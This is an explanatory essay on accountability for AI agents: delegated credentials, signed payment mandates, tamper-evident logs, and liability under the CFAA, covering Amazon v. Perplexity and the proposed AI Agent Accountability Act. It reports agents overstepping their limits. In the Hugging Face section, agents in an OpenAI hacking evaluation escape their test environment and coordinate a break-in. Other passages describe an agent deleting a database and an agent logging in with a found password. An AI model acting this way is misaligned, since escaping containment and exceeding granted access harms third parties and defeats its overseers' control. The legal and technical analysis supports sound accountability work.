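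The limits can describe tasks, such as "recover my refund", or resources, such as "read the order history". South and colleagues would start with resources because ordinary software can enforce those limits. If someone tricks the model into trying to delete the order history, the system still blocks the deletion. A language model could turn the owner's plain instructions into precise rules for the owner to approve, but it might make mistakes that the owner doesn't notice. Asking the owner to confirm every unusual step could again lead them to approve requests without reading them. The NIST specialists compare this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person taps "allow".

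At PocketOS, a token limited to managing web domains would have kept the agent from deleting the database, as long as Railway's system enforced the limit. South and colleagues acknowledge that a third party's reliability can become the point of failure.

A verified permission could also simplify disputes about apparent authority, because a third party could check what the agent was allowed to do instead of relying on appearances. South and colleagues compare this to the security procedures that UETA encourages parties to agree on for electronic transactions.

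### Handing work to a second agent

The shop's agent might ask a second agent to search the order history. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, sets out how permissions should pass between them. Nobody can delegate more permission than they have, and the service must check the whole chain of delegation back to the user. The proposal also recommends time limits and lets services restrict the chain's length.

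The first agent can have only permissions that the owner has, and the second agent can have only permissions that the first has. Suppose the owner lets the first agent read the order history and spend $2,000, and the first agent lets the second read orders from 2026 but spend nothing. If the second agent tries to buy something, the seller's system finds that it has no permission to spend and refuses the purchase.

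Applying this rule to each credential separately is not enough when the permission limits an amount. The first agent could give ten other agents credentials to spend $2,000 each. No single credential would exceed the owner's limit, but together they would allow $20,000 of spending. Someone has to keep a running total, just as a refund approval system must add up small claims to detect that an agent has split a large one.

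Agents from different companies may also interpret the same instruction differently. South and colleagues give the example of a project management agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data and passes on the user's limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with its precise interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of a specific dataset. The user or the project management agent approves this interpretation, and the approval goes into the log.

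These designs go beyond what is in use. *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a delegation chain that others could verify cryptographically. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, was still at an early stage. For now, a merchant will usually be unable to check a permission that has passed through several agents.

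Delegated credentials also create a privacy problem. The identity provider takes part in each login, so it can see which services a person's agents use and build a detailed profile. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, so that services cannot combine their records. Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed statement that an agent can present without involving the issuer each time. The agent can disclose only the parts that are necessary. The shop's agent might prove that it represents a registered business with a $2,000 limit without naming the business.

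This protects the shop's privacy from merchants, but accountability still requires someone to know which shop is behind the pseudonym. Chan and colleagues propose releasing identifying information only when an investigator shows a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. That seems a reasonable compromise for a business buying supplies. It gives less protection to a dissident who fears the government, because the government may control the adjudicator.

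### Signed payment mandates

A delegated credential can allow an agent to buy things in general, while a payment mandate is a signed record of what the user approved for a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, provides a format for such mandates because existing payment systems were designed for a human clicking "buy". A card network or bank still moves the money.

In AP2's first version, as PayPal describes it, a user who was present signed a cart that the merchant had already signed, while an absent user signed conditions in advance, such as a budget and a product category. The current version uses two main documents. The merchant receives a checkout mandate, which covers what the user is buying, and a separate payment mandate authorises the payment.

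Each mandate can be open or closed. An open checkout mandate sets out the user's conditions before anyone has chosen the exact goods. In a closed one, either the user or the agent authorises a specific, final order. A user can therefore sign an open mandate on Friday and let the agent complete the purchase on Saturday.

The evidence also includes the merchant's offer. UCP, a shopping protocol that can use AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the full order, including the merchant's signature. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the buyer's side then adds a signature that covers the merchant's. If either side later changed the price or quantity, the signatures would no longer match the order.

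AP2 also requires the merchant to verify that the agent has approval to buy these particular items, and the merchant's payment processor to verify that the payment credential covers this order. A "trusted surface", such as a secure screen on the user's phone, must obtain the user's informed consent before creating a mandate with the user's signature. Without a trusted surface, an agent could ask its user to approve one thing and put something else in the mandate.

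### Monitoring and activity logs

Credentials and mandates set limits in advance, while monitoring can catch an agent as it does something wrong. Monitoring does not always require a log. A messaging app, for example, can block an abusive message without storing it. Chan and colleagues report that some cloud companies offered language models without logging while still monitoring for abuse, though Google's version kept records for 72 hours.

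A monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best for clear rules such as spending limits and forbidden tools. It can also compare the actions of several agents, which may reveal collusion if prices that look normal for each agent change together. When the monitor finds a problem, the deployer can pause the agent until the user confirms the action, as a bank holds a suspicious card payment.

Logs are more useful for harm that takes longer to notice. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates. Its bias might become apparent only after years of decisions, so the company would have to keep the logs long after replacing the agent.

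A useful log entry would identify the agent, the permission it used, the action, the result and the time. For example, an entry might show that at 10:42 on Saturday, agent 71 used delegation token 19 and checkout mandate 8 to order 1,000 boxes at $2 each, and that the merchant accepted. Other entries could cover what the agent read, its written reasoning, and what it stored in memory. The agent provider and the merchant can each log the same order, which makes it harder for either to invent a different version.

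Software can also make later changes to a log detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. For entry n, it calculates a fingerprint hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is a hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and eₙ is the text of the entry. If someone alters an entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

In a simplified calculation, the fingerprint starts at zero. For each entry, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the owner set a limit of 1,000 boxes and later changes the log to show 100.

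| Log entry | Number in the entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's limit on boxes | 1,000, changed to 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Price per box in dollars | 2 | 95 | 111 |
| Boxes ordered | 1,000 | 954 | 453 |

The owner changed only the first entry, but the last fingerprint is now 453 instead of 954. It would be easy to find other numbers that also produce a final fingerprint of 954. But with a real hash function such as SHA-256, no practical amount of computing could find a different log with the same final fingerprint.

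However, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recalculate all the fingerprints. To detect this, an outsider has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the agent provider's software had sent 954 to the merchant with the order, the merchant would know that a log ending in 453 was not the original. Anything added after the software last sent a fingerprint could still be changed or removed. A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

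Detailed logs are expensive to keep, take expertise to analyse, and seriously threaten privacy. If agents do most of a person's errands, their logs describe that person's life, and a government could obtain them from a few large deployers more easily than it could watch the person. Chan and colleagues would therefore record more about riskier activities, and let most researchers and officials see only totals or records without names.

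A company can delete personal data, as privacy law may require, without breaking the chain if its software puts only a fingerprint of each entry in the chain and stores the text elsewhere. The company should add a random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, since otherwise someone could guess a short entry and check whether the fingerprint matched.

### A disputed order for boxes

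Suppose the shop owner tells the agent on Friday to buy shipping boxes. The owner approves an open checkout mandate for up to 1,000 boxes at no more than $2 each, valid until Monday. On Saturday, the agent orders 1,000 boxes from a packaging merchant for $2,000. When the boxes arrive, the owner says they wanted only 100 and demands a refund.

The merchant can first check the agent identifier. If the issuer's signature is valid and the agent proved it held the right key, the order came from the agent registered to this shop, unless someone had stolen the key. Next, the merchant can check that the owner signed the delegation token, and that the token allowed this kind of purchase and had not expired by Saturday. The merchant also needs its own record that the owner had not withdrawn the token by then, because a check weeks later may show only the token's current status. If another agent placed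 the order, the merchant has to repeat these checks for each handover.

The open mandate shows that the owner permitted 1,000 boxes at $2. The closed mandate shows what the agent ordered and contains the merchant's signed offer, so the shop cannot claim that the offer was for 100. The payment processor can confirm that the payment credential covered this order. The merchant can also compare its log with the agent provider's, though it may need the shop's agreement or a court order to see the provider's log.

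With these records, the merchant has a strong case that the shop authorised the order. The shop could still invoke UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected orders, if the applicable law includes it, by arguing that it had never bought more than 100 boxes. But the shop had signed a limit of 1,000, so it would struggle to show that the merchant should have known the order was unexpected. If the mandate had allowed only 100 boxes, the order should have failed the merchant's check, and the merchant would probably have to take back 900 boxes.

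Perhaps the owner typed "100", the agent wrote "1,000" in the draft mandate, and the owner approved it without reading. The signature is real, so the merchant would probably still win. The owner might have a claim against the agent provider, depending on what the approval screen displayed. If an employee approved the mandate on the owner's unlocked phone, the signature would show whose key was used but not who pressed the button.

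AP2's designers expected a card network or government agency to use mandates in such disputes to assign liability to the user, merchant or card issuer, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a summary of the first version. An illustrative table in the specification distinguished wrong purchases that the user had approved from those the user had not. The table could guide a card network's rules, but a court would still apply contract law.

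### Standards in 2026

Agent designers today can choose from many partly overlapping standards. In the United States, NIST is supporting industry-led standards and open-source protocols for agents, as well as research on agent security and identity. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments between February and April 2026 on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to log agents' actions in a tamper-proof way, how to connect an agent's identity to a human's, and how to limit access when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need.

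*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) announced a conference session for 10 November, by which time over 600 formal responses had arrived. It describes the demonstration project as "planned", but the NCCoE's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes it as "potential" and invites further comments. NIST has therefore not yet produced a standard for agent identity.

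Companies agree on some of what it should contain. The Technology Policy Institute read the filings in a related NIST consultation and found support for giving agents unique, verifiable credentials with limited permissions that can be revoked at machine speed. It also found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

The NIST project proposed by Booth and colleagues would initially cover only agents inside organisations, excluding outside agents from untrusted sources, though it may cover public-facing agents later. This is a sensible place to start, because a company can give its own agents credentials and control the systems they use. But it leaves out the packaging merchant, who has to decide whether to trust an unknown shop's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026),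 a report for the Australian government, found that an organisation loses control over failures as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. It also found that some necessary safeguards depend on identity standards that do not yet exist.

Payment companies have moved faster on transactions between parties that don't know each other. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passwordless login standards, announced a working group on how agents authenticate and a separate effort on payments. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair the authentication group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Google contributed AP2, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible system for recording what a user authorised.

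Google's donation of its agent payments protocol to the FIDO Alliance is a reason for optimism about a common standard, but also for concern about who will control it. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, observes that the donation helps Google stay deeply embedded in agent payments. Rules set by a neutral body are still better than one company's private rules, particularly if small merchants and consumer groups can influence the body's decisions.

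It is unclear how much of this merchants actually use. AP2 launched in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, according to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*. But in early 2026, Mao, Wang and colleagues described it in *SoK* as a proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, the most mature of the agent payment protocols they studied because it was already running on Tempo's payment network. DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026. Companies have shown that such payments are possible, but a merchant cannot yet expect every customer's agent to present a signed mandate.

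Even a good standard may be too inconvenient for consumers. South and colleagues compare setting up an agent under their scheme to setting up a new email program, where the user must log in to one service after another. The NIST specialists expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### Users who avoid identification

A fraudster has no reason to register an agent or follow an identification standard, however well designed. Chan and colleagues note that users can download an agent and run it on their own computers, with no deployer to attach identifiers or keep logs. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can use relatively simple methods to remove or forge the marks that identify AI-generated content.

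Supporters therefore want other businesses to enforce it. A bank could refuse payments from unidentified agents, and cloud companies could require customers who run very large numbers of agents to show that they have identifiers and logs. The fraudster's agent would then have to pretend to be human. Websites could test for agents, but the tests would have to keep up with rapidly improving models. Websites could also demand proof of identity for high-risk actions, although agents might forge or steal the documents.

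Requiring agent identifiers would also affect people who do not use agents. If a website needs to know that visitors without an identifier are human, those visitors may all have to prove it. They could use a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Enforcement through cloud companies is more worrying because a few of them dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would mean monitoring much of society.

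Identification is most useful when users are careless but not dishonest. Neither the owner of PocketOS nor the shopkeeper who wanted a refund was hiding from anyone, and both would probably have accepted an identifier and a log as standard features of the product. In such cases, the records could help a court decide how to divide the loss, if investigators can link the agent's actions to an account.

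The shop's agent logged in to the supplier's system with a password it had found, and the system treated it as a human user, so an identifier alone would not have revealed it. But the supplier could have required each login to include proof that the user held a secret key stored on an approved device. The agent would then have needed the key as well as the password. The NIST specialists recommend a similar method for access tokens, called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession.

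## Who acted, and who intended the harm

Even if the identifiers and logs show the supplier that the shop's agent made the login, the supplier must still persuade a court that the login was legally the shop's act. If it relies on a law against hacking, it must usually also show that the shop intended the login. People who trust existing law think courts can decide both questions under current rules. Many who want new statutes doubt this, especially about intent.

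The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, has covered nearly any computer on the internet since 1996, and victims who lose at least $5,000 within a year can sue. One of its central provisions punishes "whoever ... intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. To apply that provision, a court has to find a person or company that accessed the computer and decide whether that same person or company did so intentionally.

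Two disputes in 2026 raised separate questions about who acted and who intended the harm. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Perplexity knew that Amazon had forbidden its agent to enter, but the parties disputed who had entered. In the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the agents itself, but nobody at the company seems to have wanted a break-in.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI start-up, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, but has an optional agent called the Assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains how the Assistant works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, an opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. When a user asks it to find an item on Amazon, for example, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply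 with instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and told Perplexity again once the Assistant began appearing there. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that identified the Assistant and would have let Amazon block it. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

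In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney indicated that the case was close but granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order barring Perplexity's agent from Amazon's store until the court decided the case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block the agent, which took the company's losses well past $5,000. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the appeal.

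Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company whose service gathered people's social media contacts in one place and caused messages to be sent through Facebook on its users' behalf. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the rule from that case is that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, and the company breaks the CFAA if it continues after a cease-and-desist letter. Amazon argued that Perplexity was in the same position because its servers directed the Assistant, which made Perplexity responsible for what the Assistant did autonomously.

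Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Perplexity said that none of its computers had ever connected to Amazon's, and that the Assistant had no intent beyond its user's instructions.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against Perplexity. Smith began with the wording of the CFAA, in which "whoever" means a person or an organisation such as a company. The Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not access anything in the sense the statute requires.

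The panel then considered whether Perplexity had used this tool to access Amazon's computers. The US Supreme Court has said that accessing means entering a computer system or part of one, such as a folder or a database. The panel held that, under this definition, the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but doing so is not by itself entering Amazon's servers. *Power Ventures* did not decide the matter, because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and focused on whether that access was authorised.

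The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil case, because the statute's words must mean the same thing in both civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity were committing a crime by shopping on Amazon, its customers might be guilty of aiding it, and the panel doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The Californian claim, under the CDAFA, failed for the same reason as the federal one. The CDAFA also covers someone who "causes" access, but the panel read liability as still depending on which person accessed or caused access, and again identified that person as the user.

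The court stressed that it had found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and it sent the case back to the district court. It did not rule on whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does, or whether a company with more control over its agent would count as accessing a site. It also left Amazon free to set rules for its customers through its terms of service. Amazon soon asked the Ninth Circuit to step in again, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

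The ruling supports the view that existing law can cope with agents, because the court applied a 1984 statute without needing a theory of machine agency. The court treated the agent as an instrument and looked for the person using it, much as the UETA drafters recommended for contracts. The case was easy in one respect, because the person who accessed the site also meant to access it. Comet's users had Amazon accounts and wanted to go there.

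The panel's reasoning about direct connections is less convincing. A criminal who takes over a stranger's computer and uses it to attack a bank has surely accessed the bank's system, even though the criminal's own machine never connected to it. Perplexity's case must therefore differ because the user chose the task and agreed to the Assistant's help. But Perplexity's servers determined nearly all the steps. The panel could have said that both the user and Perplexity accessed Amazon, and it never fully explains why only the user did.

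In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), who had called the district court's decision "shockingly poor", welcomes its replacement but notes that it distinguishes *Power Ventures* without overturning it. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, predicts that courts will now examine closely what each provider does to help its users, and that a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" will be treated as the one who acted. He expects inconsistent results and high legal costs.

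If users are the ones accessing the site, Amazon may be able to sue them for breaking its terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray says companies can still bring claims for breach of contract, unfair competition or trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). In an earlier dispute over automated copying of public profiles, the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ had not accessed LinkedIn without authorisation under the CFAA. But the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and LinkedIn obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction.

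### Agents that run on the provider's servers

The result depended largely on Comet's design, and many agents work differently. Suppose a user asks an agent running in a provider's data centre to buy a kettle. The provider's computer opens the shop's website, logs in with the user's password and places the order. The user has made the same request as before, but the shop's server now receives the traffic from the provider.

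Ropes & Gray expects that an agent may fare worse under the CFAA if it communicates directly with someone else's servers rather than through the user's device. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, advises operators to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents visit. A provider that ignored a cease-and-desist letter would look much like Power Ventures.

The provider could still argue that the Assistant is a tool wherever it runs, and that the user decides to shop. Goldman mentions the Cablevision case, in which a company ran a remote video recorder for its customers. The court treated the customers as the ones making the copies because they pressed the button, even though the copying happened on the company's equipment. That was a copyright case, and an agent does far more between the button press and the result than a video recorder does. Still, I would not assume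 that a hosted agent's actions are always the provider's.

It would be odd if responsibility depended only on where the browser runs. A provider could then make its customers the ones who legally act by moving a few pieces of software from its data centre to their laptops, without changing what the agent does. That would be close to following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A better test would consider who chose the site, who chose the steps, and who knew that the site's owner had objected. The Ninth Circuit left room for such a test when it declined to decide what would happen if Perplexity exercised more control.

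The ruling helps the supplier show access, because if the user accesses whatever the agent accesses, the shop accessed the supplier's computer. But the supplier must also show intent, and the shop owner did not intend that access. The CFAA's provisions on damage, such as deleted records, do not remove this requirement, because even those that apply to accidental damage require intentional access. Nor can the agent violate the statute, whatever was going on inside it, because it is not a "whoever", the statute's word for those it covers.

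### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The best-known example of a break-in by LLM agents that nobody ordered happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents, which were not acting for a user, got out of an environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

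OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face reported in its own account that an autonomous agent had run the attack from start to finish, and that the attack was unlike anything it had handled before. METR, the safety evaluator, later investigated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

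This case is relevant to agents that act for users because it removes most of the difficulties other than intent. OpenAI trained the models, built the test and ran the agents, so it was the developer, deployer and user. No contract had shifted the risk to a shopkeeper. The agents ran for OpenAI's own purposes, so it can't use the argument that worked for Perplexity, that the customer was the one accessing the site. If the law still has trouble holding anyone responsible, intent must be the reason.

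### Why intent is hard to prove

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that any of the long reports on the incident "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026), in the CyberScoop article *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains why prosecutors are unlikely to bring such an indictment. Under Justice Department policy, they should be ready to show that the defendant knew, when acting, why the access was not allowed, but as far as anyone knows, no human at OpenAI directed or suggested the attack. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

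Ohm's substitution replaces the agent with an employee, who has a state of mind that the law recognises. American courts generally hold a company criminally responsible when an employee commits a crime at work partly for the company's benefit. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to complete a test, the employee's intent would have been attributed to OpenAI, but an agent that is legally a tool has no intent to attribute.

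The law works much better when a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. At the same hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos described an AI model that guided attackers into the control network of a water facility. Those attackers meant to get in, however much of the work the model did, and a prosecutor who can find them can charge them.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, offers a way to hold the developers accountable as well. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say that it had no idea they would, but Johnson quotes Kajunju as saying that after the second, third or fourth incident, "we can't say that anymore". Many more incidents have followed. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) reported in early August that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out during tests and breached other organisations.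 By the end of September, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had also breached Australian government systems.

This is a strong argument that such hacks are foreseeable, but a weaker one that anyone intended them. If a developer knows that its agents escape in one of every 1,000 tests and runs 10,000 tests, it can expect about ten escapes, but it does not know which tests will go wrong or whose computers the agents will reach. Car manufacturers know that some of their cars will kill people, and nobody says that they intend those deaths. The usual legal term for consciously taking an unjustified risk is recklessness, and the CFAA's provision on access requires more than that.

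This could change depending on when OpenAI's staff learned of the breach. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of 15 states refers to a breach that lasted for days. If staff saw on the first day that agents were inside another company's network and let them continue until the third, a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers from the time staff noticed. If staff found out only afterwards, that argument fails. The states are demanding transparency from OpenAI, and the most useful disclosure would be a record of who saw which alert and when.

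Objective standards like those Ayres and Balkin recommend would remove the need to determine who intended the harm, but a court cannot ignore the word "intentionally" in a criminal statute just because a new technology makes it inconvenient.

### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

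LASST relies on California's CDAFA instead of the federal statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused someone or something to access them. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of using Hugging Face's data without permission and introducing a "computer contaminant".

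LASST has a much better case than Amazon did on who acted. The Ninth Circuit asked which person accessed the computer or caused the access, and in LASST's case OpenAI is the only candidate. In any case, a California court does not have to follow a federal court's reading of California law.

It is harder to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST invokes AB 316, the Californian law under which defendants cannot argue that their AI caused the harm autonomously, and says that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. But AB 316 only removes a defence. LASST still has to prove knowledge, and OpenAI can deny that it knew without mentioning autonomy. LASST might reply that "none of us knew what the agents were doing" is the autonomy defence in other words. A judge could accept that, but I think OpenAI has the better reading, because the legislature left defendants free to contest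 the rest of the plaintiff's case.

Besides relying on AB 316, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. LASST may not need AB 316 if it can prove that OpenAI knew this before or during the intrusion.

LASST may also be the wrong party to bring this suit. AB 316 refers to AI that harmed "the plaintiff", but the hacked computers belonged to Hugging Face. A court could dismiss the suit for that reason without deciding what "knowingly" means for an agent.

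### What negligence could still reach

Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a human and leave nobody responsible. After the Hugging Face break-in, that looks right about criminal law. It is less clearly right about compensation, because negligence does not require anyone to have intended the break-in or even known about it.

Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI chose to test its models' hacking ability and relied on the test environment's isolation, which failed. It could add that OpenAI ran the test with the models' safety refusals turned down, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports. This type of harm was easy to foresee, because agents told to practise breaking into computers might reach a real one. The court would then compare OpenAI's precautions with those a careful laboratory would have taken.

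The claim could still fail. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to strangers whose systems its test agents might reach. It would also have to show that it can recover the cost of investigating and cleaning up, even if a court treats this as purely financial loss. OpenAI could argue that its containment was as good as anyone's at the time. Hugging Face has demanded $100 million, and a court would want to see how it arrived at that figure.

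Ohm also told senators at the hearing that, beyond the hacking statutes, state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could support claims over agents' attacks, according to Roll Call. He described the common law as flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations, but he did not think it was sufficient and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

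This would get Hugging Face compensation but would not get anyone convicted of a crime, though some people think a company that lets hundreds of agents attack another company deserves a conviction. The supplier has a weaker case for compensation than Hugging Face because the shop owner did nothing as obviously risky, and the developer of the shop's agent was not running a hacking test.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

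Senator Josh Hawley chaired the hearing and used it to promote a remedy for the problem of intent. He and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day, 1 October, in a release carried by the Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they planned to introduce it.

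The bill would amend the CFAA and create separate duties for the people who operate agents and the people who build them. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a report for Taiwan's Sun Media, describes them as follows:

- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

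The US attorney general and state attorneys general could act against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit CFAA hacking offences. Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

The operator's duty is awkwardly phrased, since software is not normally reckless. It most likely means that an operator is liable for knowingly running an agent and recklessly letting it cause damage. That would match Roll Call's description, in which Hawley wanted AI companies to answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The developer's duty is stricter than Hawley's phrase suggests, because failing to take reasonable precautions against something one should have known about is ordinary negligence, which does not require recklessness.

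Under the developer's duty, a prosecutor in the Hugging Face case would no longer need to find an OpenAI employee who wanted the attack or knew that it was happening. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing that they had some. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The shop owner would probably not be liable. Asking for a refund is not reckless, unless the agent had tried to break in the month before and the owner kept using it. The supplier would turn to the developer, which presumably knew what its model could do. If the developer's safeguards were poor, the supplier could claim the full $1 million from a company able to pay it. But if the agent broke in despite good safeguards, the supplier would still have no one to recover the money from.

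Much depends on who counts as the operator. The shop owner typed the request, but the agent provider's servers may have chosen the steps. In the *Amazon* litigation, two courts took nine months to reach a tentative answer to a very similar question. If Congress leaves "operator" vague, the first defendants will each argue that someone else was operating the agent.

Bailey told Johnson that it is unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to be technology neutral. A break-in is equally harmful whether an agent, a badly written script or a careless contractor causes it, and a special rule for agents invites disputes over which programs are agents. Supporters of an amendment can answer that the CFAA's apparent neutrality already favours people who use agents, since the intent requirement is easy to meet for a human intruder and nearly impossible to meet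 for an autonomous one.

The criminal part troubles me more, because criminal law usually reserves prison for people who knew they were doing wrong or consciously ignored a serious risk. A developer that should have known something, but didn't, has done neither. Nearly every capable model can now hack to some extent, so the knowledge requirement would rarely protect anyone, and whether an executive went to prison would depend on what a jury later thought of the safeguards. It is reasonable to make companies pay on that basis, but imprisoning people needs either a higher standard, such as the recklessness Hawley spoke of, or a much more precise definition of a reasonable safeguard.

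Open-weight models would be a particular difficulty because, as 葉 notes, users can remove their protections. Developers would want to know whether a safeguard that users can remove counts as reasonable. The bill is also narrower than its title suggests. It deals with hacking, so it would not help PocketOS's customers, whose records disappeared because an agent used a token that permitted deletion.

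Its political prospects are uncertain. At the hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. At the White House the day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, saw growing agreement that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

LaCasse reports that Ohm would amend the CFAA differently, by letting people sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury and death. The proposal avoids imprisoning people for carelessness. It would help the supplier only if Congress also removed the requirement to prove intentional access, because the CFAA already lets victims sue and their claims fail on that requirement.

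### What would settle the matter

The district court has the *Amazon* case again and could still answer the question of who acts, since fuller evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant more closely than the panel supposed. A ruling on an agent in a provider's data centre would be more useful, because the court would have to decide whether the browser's location or the user's choice matters. If another federal appeals court disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, the Supreme Court might take up the question.

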